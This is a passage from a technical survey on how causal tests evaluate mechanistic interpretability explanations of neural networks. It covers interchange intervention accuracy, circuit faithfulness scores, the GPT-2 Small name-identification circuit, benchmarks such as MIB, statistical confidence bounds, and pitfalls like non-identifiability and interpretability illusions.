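| Base with the first unit swapped | −0.2 | 4.2 | 5.92 |
| Base with the second unit swapped | −0.6 | 11.4 | 16.08 |
| Base with only a + b swapped | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS), from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns such directions. It starts with a random rotation of activation space. For each pair of inputs, it rotates the activations from both runs, copies one or more of the rotated coordinates from source to base, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's prediction, while keeping the network and the algorithm fixed. A later variant also learns how many coordinates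 to swap.

The hypothesis supplies the targets for this search, so a high IIA on the training pairs is weak evidence, and the tester needs to check the result on new pairs. The restriction to rotations also matters, because without some such limit on the alignment map, almost any network can match any algorithm, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

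An intermediate IIA can be hard to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C", where each part was true half the time. DAS found a place in the seventh layer that seemed to store the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The match was best on inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C.

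This suggests that the activation stored C, not the answer. If so, copying it from an input where only "A and B" is true would carry over "false", although that input's answer is "true". An activation that stored only C would have an IIA of about 0.81 on random pairs, close to the measured 0.78. The hypothesis was therefore right about some inputs and wrong about others, rather than roughly right about all of them. By sorting the inputs, Li and colleagues discovered that the algorithm needed a separate variable for "A and B".

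### Swaps that should change nothing

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) briefly describes causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about what a model computes by replacing activations with values from inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model should behave as before.

If a model computes a + b + c and our hypothesis is that one activation stores only a + b, that activation should be the same for (1, 2, 3) and (3, 0, 8), because a + b is 3 in both. Copying it from the run on the second input into the run on the first should leave the output at 6. If the activation stores b + c instead, the copied value is 8 and the output becomes 1 + 8 = 9, so the hypothesis fails.

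An activation that the network ignores would also pass this swap test. But a hypothesis also implies that some parts of the network are irrelevant, so the tester can replace the activations there with ones from random inputs, which should not change the output. If the network stores a + b in one of those parts, the replacement will disrupt the output and show that the hypothesis is wrong.

### How much of the behaviour does a circuit preserve?

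The usual test of a circuit keeps its components and replaces the activations of all the others. Mueller and colleagues score the result with the ratio

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance on the task, such as the lead of "Mary" over "John". N is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the network with every component's activation replaced.

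Suppose "Mary" leads by 4 in the full network, leads by 3 when only the circuit is intact, and trails by 1 when no component is intact. Then f = (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the difference between the empty circuit and the full network. Simply dividing the circuit's lead by the full network's lead gives 3/4, or 75%, so two papers could report different faithfulness for the same experiment. The choice of replacement values can also change the score, since it affects both m(C) and m(∅).

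The ratio can exceed 1 because some components work against the correct answer. A circuit that leaves them out might give "Mary" a lead of 5, for an f of 1.2. That is good if the aim is to find the components that help with the task, but bad if the aim is to describe everything the network does. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, one that rewards a high f for the first aim and one that rewards an f close to 1 for the second. Both combine results for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, so that neither depends on an arbitrary choice of size.

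### How GPT-2 Small picks the right name

The best-known circuit comes from the task with Mary and John, called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, by an average of 3.56 logits. They then worked backwards from the output to find the attention heads responsible.

The main tool was path patching, which copies a head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen paths. This separates the head's direct effect on the output from its effects through other heads. The results pointed to three heads in the later layers, called name movers, that copy a name to the output. On average, they put 59% of their attention on the correct name. Two other heads lowered the correct name's score.

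Wang and colleagues next found four heads that affect where the name movers attend. When they patched these four, the name movers attended more to the repeated name, John. The four heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. In outline, the circuit finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

Further swaps showed that the heads that detect the repetition mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, not which name it is. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' activations with ones from sentences that signalled a different position for the repeated name, the correct name's lead fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the four later heads. When the names were different but the positions the same, it fell less than 8% as much.

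The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, the correct name still led by about 3.1 logits, or 87% of the original lead. Removing heads in suitable combinations showed that each contributed at least 1%. But they left the MLP blocks intact, and the model can't do the task without them, so the 26 heads are not a complete mechanism.

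Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. The model may have learned to compensate because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, but the researchers didn't test this.

A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still omit backup heads. If a network had two identical mechanisms and either could produce the answer alone, a circuit containing just one would score perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether both responded alike. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 logits of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, but clearly failed this test.

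The 26-head circuit passed when researchers removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, almost as much as the original lead, so the explanation was still missing something in the model.

The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating the correct name should lead it to choose the wrong one more often. When they inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary, the correct name, again, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how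 the heads behave on the new sentences.

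## Do causal tests separate right from wrong explanations better than other metrics?

Wang and colleagues' own tests showed that their circuit was incomplete, but nobody has a complete explanation of GPT-2 Small to compare the circuit with. In 2026, Méloux and colleagues built a collection of systems with explanations labelled as right or wrong, to find out which metrics can distinguish the two.

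It contains ten simulated systems, mostly from outside AI. One is a gas of interacting particles, explained by a gas law. Another is an old microprocessor, the MOS 6502, simulated transistor by transistor and explained by its logic gates or its instructions. Others include predators and prey, the spread of heat, a gene network and a small Tracr transformer. For each system, the researchers specified how its detailed states translate into the explanation's variables. They also made broken versions by altering the system, the explanation or the translation.

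They then ran more than thirty metrics on the valid and broken versions. Some metrics compare outputs in ordinary runs, some compare responses to changed inputs, and some, such as probes, look for information in the system's internal states. Causal metrics intervene inside the system. Metrics based on causal abstraction consistently had the highest AUROC and could be used on every system. Several other metrics gave high error scores even to valid explanations.

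All these explanations are simpler models of a system, not heat maps or rationales. The metrics included infidelity, but it was rewritten to compare how two models respond to changes. The results therefore don't show that causal tests inside a network are better than comprehensiveness or deletion curves, which already intervene on the input.

### Six planted errors

Méloux and colleagues also designed six small tests with errors that only interventions would expose, so it is unsurprising that none of the non-causal metrics did consistently well. The table compares IIA with the researchers' own metric, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). A metric detects an error if its scores for the valid and broken versions differ significantly over 100 runs.

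| Planted error | IIA | CAE without disturbing "irrelevant" parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden resource affects the final number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| A backup path can produce the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| An intermediate variable has the wrong value | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The explanation claims an effect that doesn't exist | Detected | Detected | Detected |
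| The explanation is wrong about a state that never occurs in ordinary runs | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The explanation leaves out an effect that does exist | Missed | Detected | Detected |

In the test with the wrong intermediate value, the system doubles its input x to get m, then adds 3. According to the explanation, m is 3x and the output is two-thirds of m, plus 3. For an input of 3, the system computes m = 6 and outputs 9, while the explanation gives m = 9 and the same output.

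IIA misses the error when m is copied from a run with an input of 6, because it compares only the outputs. The system receives 12 and the explanation receives 18, but both output 15. CAE can expose the error by setting m to the same number in both. When m is 9, the system outputs 12 but the explanation predicts 9.

Whether this is a real error depends on the translation. If the explanation's m stands for 1.5 times the system's m, every prediction is correct, just as a network can store a + b multiplied by 10. Méloux and colleagues fixed the translation in advance, so they count the mismatch as an error. Arguably, IIA failed to detect an error in scale rather than in the mechanism.

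Two other IIA results are puzzling. In the last test in the table, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and outputs 1.5m + 0.5, but the explanation claims that the output is 3x + 2 whatever m is. If a tester copies m from a run with x = 2 into a run with x = 1, the system outputs 8 and the explanation predicts 5. An ordinary interchange intervention should therefore detect the error, but IIA missed it. IIA did detect an error that appears only in states that don't occur in ordinary runs, even though swaps between ordinary runs should never produce those states. Both results may depend on how the researchers implemented IIA or added noise, so they may not apply to every version of it.

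### Disturbing the parts that shouldn't matter

CAE is the average disagreement between the explanation and the system over many interventions:

CAE = average of D(explanation's result, system's translated result)

D measures how different two results are. In each trial, the tester sets one or more of the explanation's variables to random values, puts the system in a matching state, runs both and compares the results. The tester can also start from the system's states and translate them into the explanation's variables.

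In some trials the tester also scrambles the parts of the system that are irrelevant according to the explanation, much as in causal scrubbing, and any change in the result adds to the error. In the backup-path test, for example, the output is "yes" if m is "yes" or if exactly one of two other variables, a and b, is "yes". According to the explanation, the output copies m. In ordinary runs a and b are always equal, so the backup path has no effect. But if the tester sets m to "no", a to "yes" and b to "no", the output is "yes", which contradicts the explanation.

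The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are a similar case, since they matter most when something disables the heads that normally do the work.

This part of CAE determined the results of the tests with the hidden resource and the backup path. With the hidden resource, the error was close to zero without the scrambling and close to one with it. But only two of the ten larger systems, the logic circuit and the gene network, have any parts that the explanation calls irrelevant. The transformer has none. A circuit in a language model usually leaves out most of the network, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the case where researchers most need this check.

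Scrambling can also make a correct explanation score worse. In the test with the state that never occurs, scrambling sometimes pushed the system into unusual states, which raised the correct explanation's error and made the broken one harder to distinguish from it.

Méloux and colleagues designed the metric that won, and they also chose the systems, planted the errors and implemented the competing metrics. They set the cut-offs for a pass after seeing the scores, although AUROC doesn't depend on cut-offs. They acknowledge that others could dispute their choices, and suggest that future versions include systems from other researchers and possibly blind evaluations. CAE also takes the translation as given, so it can't by itself rule out a translation contrived to make a bad explanation pass.

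### Are 30 interventions enough?

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish the broken version from the valid one almost every time. The gas needed more because its measurements vary more from run to run. But this result comes from comparing two sets of scores, one from an explanation already known to be right. Someone testing a single new explanation has no such comparison, so they have to decide what counts as a high error.

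The number of trials also depends on how often the explanation is wrong. If it fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random trials all miss the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of at least one failure, a tester needs about 3/p trials:

| Share of inputs on which the explanation fails | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With 30 trials, a tester would miss an error that affects 1% of inputs about 74% of the time.

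Méloux and colleagues checked this relationship on Tracr transformers that rank the numbers in a list. Their wrong explanation claimed that if the first number was the smallest, it received the highest rank instead of the lowest. This error affects, on average, one in every ℓ random lists, where ℓ is the list's length. For lengths from 2 to 15, the number of interventions needed rose linearly with ℓ, as expected. A larger network therefore doesn't need more trials just because it is larger, although each trial takes more computation.

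### A shared benchmark for language models

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, uses causal tests to compare methods on trained language models. Its four main tasks are choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small model the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

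Each prompt has fixed partner prompts for the swaps, so every method is tested on the same comparisons. The researchers keep part of the test data private to make it harder to tune a method to the answers.

One track asks for circuits. Its two scores separate finding the parts that help with a task from finding everything that affects the answer, because papers had used "faithfulness" for both. If f(k) is the circuit faithfulness when the circuit contains a share k of the network's connections, the scores are

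CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, should be high. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, should be close to zero. If f were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD 0.2. If f were 0.8 at every size, CPR would be 0.8, but CMD would still be 0.2.

The table's AUROC column shows how well each method ranked the connections of the known circuit, and the other columns give CMD. Versions of EAP marked "swaps" estimate the effect of replacing activations with those from a partner prompt, while versions marked "averages" use average activations instead. Information flow routes is a non-causal method that keeps a connection if the activations at its two ends are similar.

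| Method | AUROC, known circuit (1 is best) | CMD, names, GPT-2 Small (0 is best) | CMD, arithmetic, Llama | CMD, harder science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | – | – |
| EAP, swaps | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, swaps | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
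| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

EAP-IG did best on average across both scores. The benchmark clearly separates most methods from random choice, but a good CMD didn't predict success on the known circuit. Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 Small, but did worse than random at ranking the known circuit's connections. EAP with averages did better than EAP with swaps on the known circuit but worse on CMD. This is a reason not to treat CMD as a substitute for a known answer, though it doesn't prove that CMD is misleading, because different models can favour different methods.

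Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for exact patching's uneven results. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of replacing many together. They also expected methods based on swaps to do better on CMD, because the benchmark uses swaps to score circuits. Occlusion had a similar advantage in the comparison of metrics for document models.

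### Do sparse autoencoders find better variables?

The other MIB track tests ways of finding where a model stores a variable from a proposed algorithm, and mostly uses IIA to score the results. It includes a set of questions about the country, continent and language of cities. Researchers can look for such variables with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns these features without using the proposed algorithm.

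Mueller and colleagues compared published sparse autoencoders with individual neurons, by which they mean the separate numbers in an activation. In both cases, a program used the proposed algorithm to select which features or neurons to swap. DAS instead learned its own directions from the algorithm. These are the average IIA results for Llama across layers, in percent:

| What the researchers swapped | Position of the right answer, colour questions | Position of the right answer, easier science questions | Whether to carry a 1 | Continent of a city |
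|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 | 74 | 54 | 75 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 69 | 47 | 68 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 | 55 | 38 | 64 |
| The whole activation | 46 | 47 | 35 | 53 |

The autoencoder features did worse than the neurons on these variables. DAS had the advantage of training on the algorithm's predictions. The result counts against using these autoencoders to find variables researchers have already chosen, but the experiment didn't test whether they could reveal variables nobody had thought of.

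The results for carrying are the hardest to interpret. Gemma's scores were at chance for every method, and Llama's were only slightly better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form these methods can't find. A low score can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the search failed.

### New entries in a shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits, and one team submitted two for finding variables.

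On GPT-2 Small's name task, an approach that averaged the results of four methods had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, and a CMD of 0.03. The same circuits can't have produced both scores, because an average f of 2.43 means an average distance from 1 of at least 1.43. A method can therefore do well on both scores without finding one circuit that meets both aims.

Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the data. This gave some of the best CMD scores, such as 0.01 for Qwen on the name task. For Llama on the colour questions, however, the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best, because the ranking depends on the metric.

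The two new methods for finding variables added non-linear steps to DAS. They raised Llama's average IIA from 58% to 70% for the country of a city. On carrying, the simpler method scored 53%, no better than DAS at 54%. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find variables that aren't in the model, so the higher scores need further checks.

MIB evaluates nearly everything with causal tests, so it can't settle whether they are better than other metrics. It shows which methods do well by those tests.

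### How much of a score is luck?

Many papers report a causal score as a single number from a limited sample of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as an estimate. The quantity to estimate is the average score over a stated population of inputs and interventions. For any score between 0 and 1, with n random trials fixed in advance, the true average lies within

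√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the measured average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

If 900 of 1,000 swaps match, the IIA is 90%, plus or minus 4.3 percentage points. With 30 swaps, the margin would be 25 points, which may be enough to expose a badly broken explanation but not to measure its error precisely. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 18,400 swaps. When each swap is scored as either right or wrong, an exact binomial interval is usually narrower, about two points either way for the 1,000 swaps above.

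This matters for small differences on leaderboards. MIB's test sets for the colour questions have only 50 items each, and one of the new methods improved on DAS there by four percentage points for Llama. Both methods were tested on the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise, but the gain could still be partly due to chance.

The formula doesn't hold if the tester keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, ranges that stay valid however often the tester checks. The simplest version widens the margin for 1,000 trials from 4.3 to 9.5 points. Another version takes advantage of scores that vary little and needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials in Asiaee's experiments.

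Testers may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. They can do this without exaggerating how common failures are by weighting the results. Suppose 90% of the intended swaps are ordinary and fail 2% of the time, while the other 10% are difficult and fail half the time. The true failure rate is 6.8%. If the tester tries equal numbers of each, the raw failure rate is 26%. Weighting each ordinary swap by 1.8 and each difficult one by 0.2 brings the estimate back to 6.8%.

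Asiaee applied the method to simplified models of networks that recognise handwritten digits and to circuits for GPT-2 Small's name task. It certified some high scores but showed that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

These ranges account only for sampling error. If the tester chooses swaps that can't expose a wrong hypothesis, as with the network that adds three digits, more trials only narrow the range around a misleading score. Asiaee requires testers to state which interventions they sampled, so readers can notice such a choice.

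### What happens with larger models?

The number of runs exact patching requires grows in proportion to the number of connections, so Mueller and colleagues could not use it on their larger models. EAP requires only a few runs regardless of the network's size, but it estimates the effects instead of measuring them. A researcher can still test the finished circuit with real swaps, but that circuit may lack important connections that the search missed.

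The largest model in MIB has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models have. Even at that size, the results depend heavily on the task. The best CMD for Llama was 0.01 on the name task but 0.18 on the harder science questions, which are closer to what people ask language models to do. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems, and proposes a five-dimension framework for judging claims about how models work.

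## What can a causal test get wrong?

More trials make a causal score more precise, but an explanation can pass the test on every possible swap and still mislead, even in a network with fewer than ten units.

### Several explanations can pass

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data leave only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) similarly asked whether only one explanation of a network passes the usual tests. They trained a network on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, which is small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit.

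There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables:

| a | b | At least one | Both | Only a | Only b | Output |
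|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues ran every circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 always gave the right answer. They then looked for logic gates that consistently matched the activations of the units in each of these circuits. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

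They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for activations that could represent the algorithms' variables. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer, possibly because they had less spare capacity. The problem also appeared in a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

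These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different if one has a single extra connection, and the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. XOR has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A stricter test that also disturbs the supposedly irrelevant parts, as the Causal Abstraction Error does, might reject some of these explanations. But two different algorithms that both get a perfect score do conflict.

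Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably.

The reply doesn't help someone who wants to know about the intermediate steps. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lending network infers each applicant's ethnicity as a step in reaching a decision. If an algorithm with that step and an algorithm without it both have an IIA of 100%, the regulator can't tell from the test whether the network infers ethnicity, even if both algorithms predict every decision correctly.

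### A flexible map can make any algorithm fit

As Sutter and colleagues proved, an alignment map without limits can match any algorithm for a task to almost any network. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
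- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The match holds for every swap that uses values from real inputs, so the IIA is perfect.

For example, suppose three units store the digits a, b and c, and the rest of the network adds them. Someone claims that the network first checks whether a + b is odd, then halves a + b, rounds down, doubles the result, adds 1 if a + b was odd, and finally adds c. This algorithm is roundabout, but it always gives a + b + c.

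To test the claim, we take the base input (1, 2, 3), where a + b is odd, and copy in "even" from the source input (4, 4, 7). The algorithm now computes 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. A rotation can't make the same change in the network, because no direction in the layer stores only whether a + b is odd. But an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table, translating the base's activations into "a + b is 3", changing the 3 to the even number 2, and translating the result back into the activations (0, 2, 3). The network then outputs 5, as predicted. Every other swap can succeed the same way, although the network never computes whether anything is odd.

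Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that don't meet the last assumption because they can't do the task. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm's only intermediate variable was the order of the names, which determines who receives the object. The map was a neural network with up to eight layers, and with it the IIA reached 100% on models whose weights were still random.

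The largest of these models began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training. A linear map reached a nearly perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained.

The flexible maps did not always achieve a high IIA. The IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the map's training data. On another task, the IIA for one of the algorithms stayed at about 50% even with a flexible map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited set of examples.

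### Which maps should count?

In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Their arguments were meant to show that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation, under a loose enough definition of computation.

Geiger and colleagues accept this result as a claim about what a network implements. In their view, a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is very complicated, because the map still lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that not every algorithm a network implements explains its behaviour. People usually want to use an explanation to predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training, and a map that works like a lookup table is unlikely to help.

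On this view, which maps should count depends on the network and what people want to predict. Linear maps are a reasonable first choice for language models. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found non-linear storage in small networks trained to repeat sequences. They also cited a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variations on a task. For example, a question about whether a price falls within a range might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

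Geiger and colleagues also point out that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding some of the maps. That difficulty does little to rule out misleading results, because on the name task the search succeeded even with random models. Testing with new names was more informative. Repeating the whole search on an untrained copy of the network is also a useful check. If the IIA is just as high there, it is weak evidence of what the network learned.

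### Replacing activations changes the rest of the run

When a tester replaces the activations outside a circuit, the components inside may receive inputs that never occur in a normal run. One circuit may perform better than another on these inputs without being a better explanation of the model.

Geng and colleagues studied how often this leads to the wrong choice between two circuits of equal size. They ran four circuit-finding methods on four language tasks, including the name task and one where the answer must be a later year than the one given. They then compared circuits found by the same method.

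Their faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. As a yardstick, they used 100 other prompts and counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. (For the year task, they counted how often the answer was a later year.) The table shows how often the score preferred the circuit that did worse on the yardstick:

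| Method | Activations from other prompts | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-wise Subnetwork Probing | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Most of these mistakes were small. With activations from other prompts, the preferred circuit was on average only one or two percentage points worse on the yardstick, but with zeros, the average loss for Edge-wise Subnetwork Probing was almost 12 points. Two other ways of calculating the score gave similar error rates.

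To check whether the replacements were responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs in which the score ranked the worse circuit above the better one on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the connections outside them to their normal values. This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

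Geng and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts per case, so some reversals could have happened by chance. They counted a reversal only if restoring the same connections also worked on prompts not used in the search. They also warn that the restored values may supply information that the circuit could not compute on its own.

### Is the yardstick any better?

The yardstick is also an intervention score. Geng and colleagues found a circuit's answers by replacing everything outside it with activations from other prompts. The yardstick therefore doesn't show what the circuit does in an undisturbed model, and it may favour scores that use the same kind of replacement. This could partly explain why the first column of the table has the lowest error rates.

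The score and the yardstick also measure different things. Suppose the full model always gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. One circuit always gives "Mary" 0.51. Another gives her 0.88 on 95 of 100 prompts and 0.45 on the other five. The first circuit's top answer is always "Mary", so it does better on the yardstick. The score ranks the second circuit higher because its probabilities are much closer to the model's. This counts as a mistake by the score, although many people would also judge the second circuit to be better.

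Results from the InterpBench models, whose circuits are known in advance, indicate that a circuit can match a model's answers very well without being the circuit the researchers built in. On all ten tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found did at least as well on the yardstick, on average, as the known circuit. On one task, they always agreed with the full model, while the known circuit agreed only 97.8% of the time.

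Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown errors in ranking behaviour, but not in identifying mechanisms. Their results are still a good reason to repeat a comparison with different replacements. If the preferred circuit changes, the original score was not enough to choose between the circuits.

### An effect through a dormant pathway

A swap can also produce the predicted output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a network has three units and receives a number x. The first unit stores x, but nothing reads it. The second unit is always 0 in normal runs, although the output would change if it weren't. The third unit also stores x, and the output is

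third unit + 2 × second unit

In a normal run, the output is simply x. Now suppose a researcher tests the direction that gives equal weight to the first two units. Swapping along this direction changes both units by the same amount:

| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with the direction swapped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
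| Base with the first two units swapped in full | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network gets x from its third unit, but the directional swap still gives the source's output, 5, and would do so for any pair of inputs. The IIA is therefore 100%, which wrongly suggests that the network uses x stored along this direction. The swap works because it combines an unused copy of x with the second unit, which is dormant in normal runs. The last row shows the mistake, because copying both units in full has no effect.

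Makelov and colleagues warned of this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes how they patched the direction that seemed to represent a feature and the behaviour changed as expected, but activating another direction at right angles to it also changed the behaviour that way.

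Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one of their arguments was that the explanations found by distributed alignment search are still useful because they let people predict and manipulate the model. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop the method, co-wrote both the warning and the reply.

Méloux and colleagues think that clarifying an explanation's purpose resolves the dispute. In the example, an engineer could use the direction to set the output to any value. But someone who tried to remove x from the network by setting the first two units to zero would find that the output was still x. The reply works for the engineer's purpose but not for finding out how the network normally computes its output.

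### Declaring the assumptions

Lin and Liu want papers to state the assumptions that connect their test results to their causal claims. For activation patching, the assumptions include that swapping activations doesn't switch on a dormant pathway, that the circuit contains every pathway that matters, and that the output measure captures the behaviour in question. A high score doesn't show that these assumptions hold.

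The idea comes from econometrics, where researchers are expected to state the assumptions under which an estimate is a causal effect. Lin and Liu propose that researchers say in the abstract whether their claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list their assumptions, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false.

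They checked ten papers on mechanistic interpretability, with one person doing the coding:

| What they looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section on the assumptions behind the causal claim | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could refute an assumption | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A score presented as causal support without a separate statement of assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Two people then coded 30 papers. They recorded none as having a section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 as presenting a score in place of assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year. An abstract would not contain a section on assumptions, so the count of zero is not evidence that the main texts lacked one. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

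Some of Lin and Liu's coding of the ten papers seems harsh. They record Wang and colleagues' paper on the name task as having no test that could refute an assumption, but Wang and colleagues searched for combinations of heads that would show their circuit to be incomplete, and reported finding some. The audit may therefore be better evidence that researchers don't label their assumptions than that they don't test them.

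Labels could still help readers see what to check. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study in which Leask and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same data. About a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. This casts doubt on the assumption that an autoencoder finds a single set of features that belongs to the model. According to Lin and Liu, earlier papers relied on that assumption without stating it.

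Declaring an assumption doesn't make it true. Lin and Liu also recognise that authors might copy standard wording without thinking about it, and want reviewers to look for specific assumptions and ways to refute them.

### Finding where an explanation holds

An explanation that is wrong overall may still be right for some inputs. Li and colleagues developed a way to find those inputs and used it to discover the missing variable in GPT-2 Small's evaluation of "(A and B) or C".

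They start with inputs the model answers correctly and link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs. Then they look for a large group in which 98% of the pairs are linked. They don't require every pair to be linked because an exact search takes a lot of computation and a few failed swaps could break up an otherwise good group. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group. If it succeeds, the group probably reflects a real distinction rather than chance results in the sample.

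In the logic task, the inputs fell into two groups, and the explanation worked well within each group but poorly between them. Li and colleagues added the missing variable, "A and B", and repeated the procedure until they had recovered all the intermediate steps.

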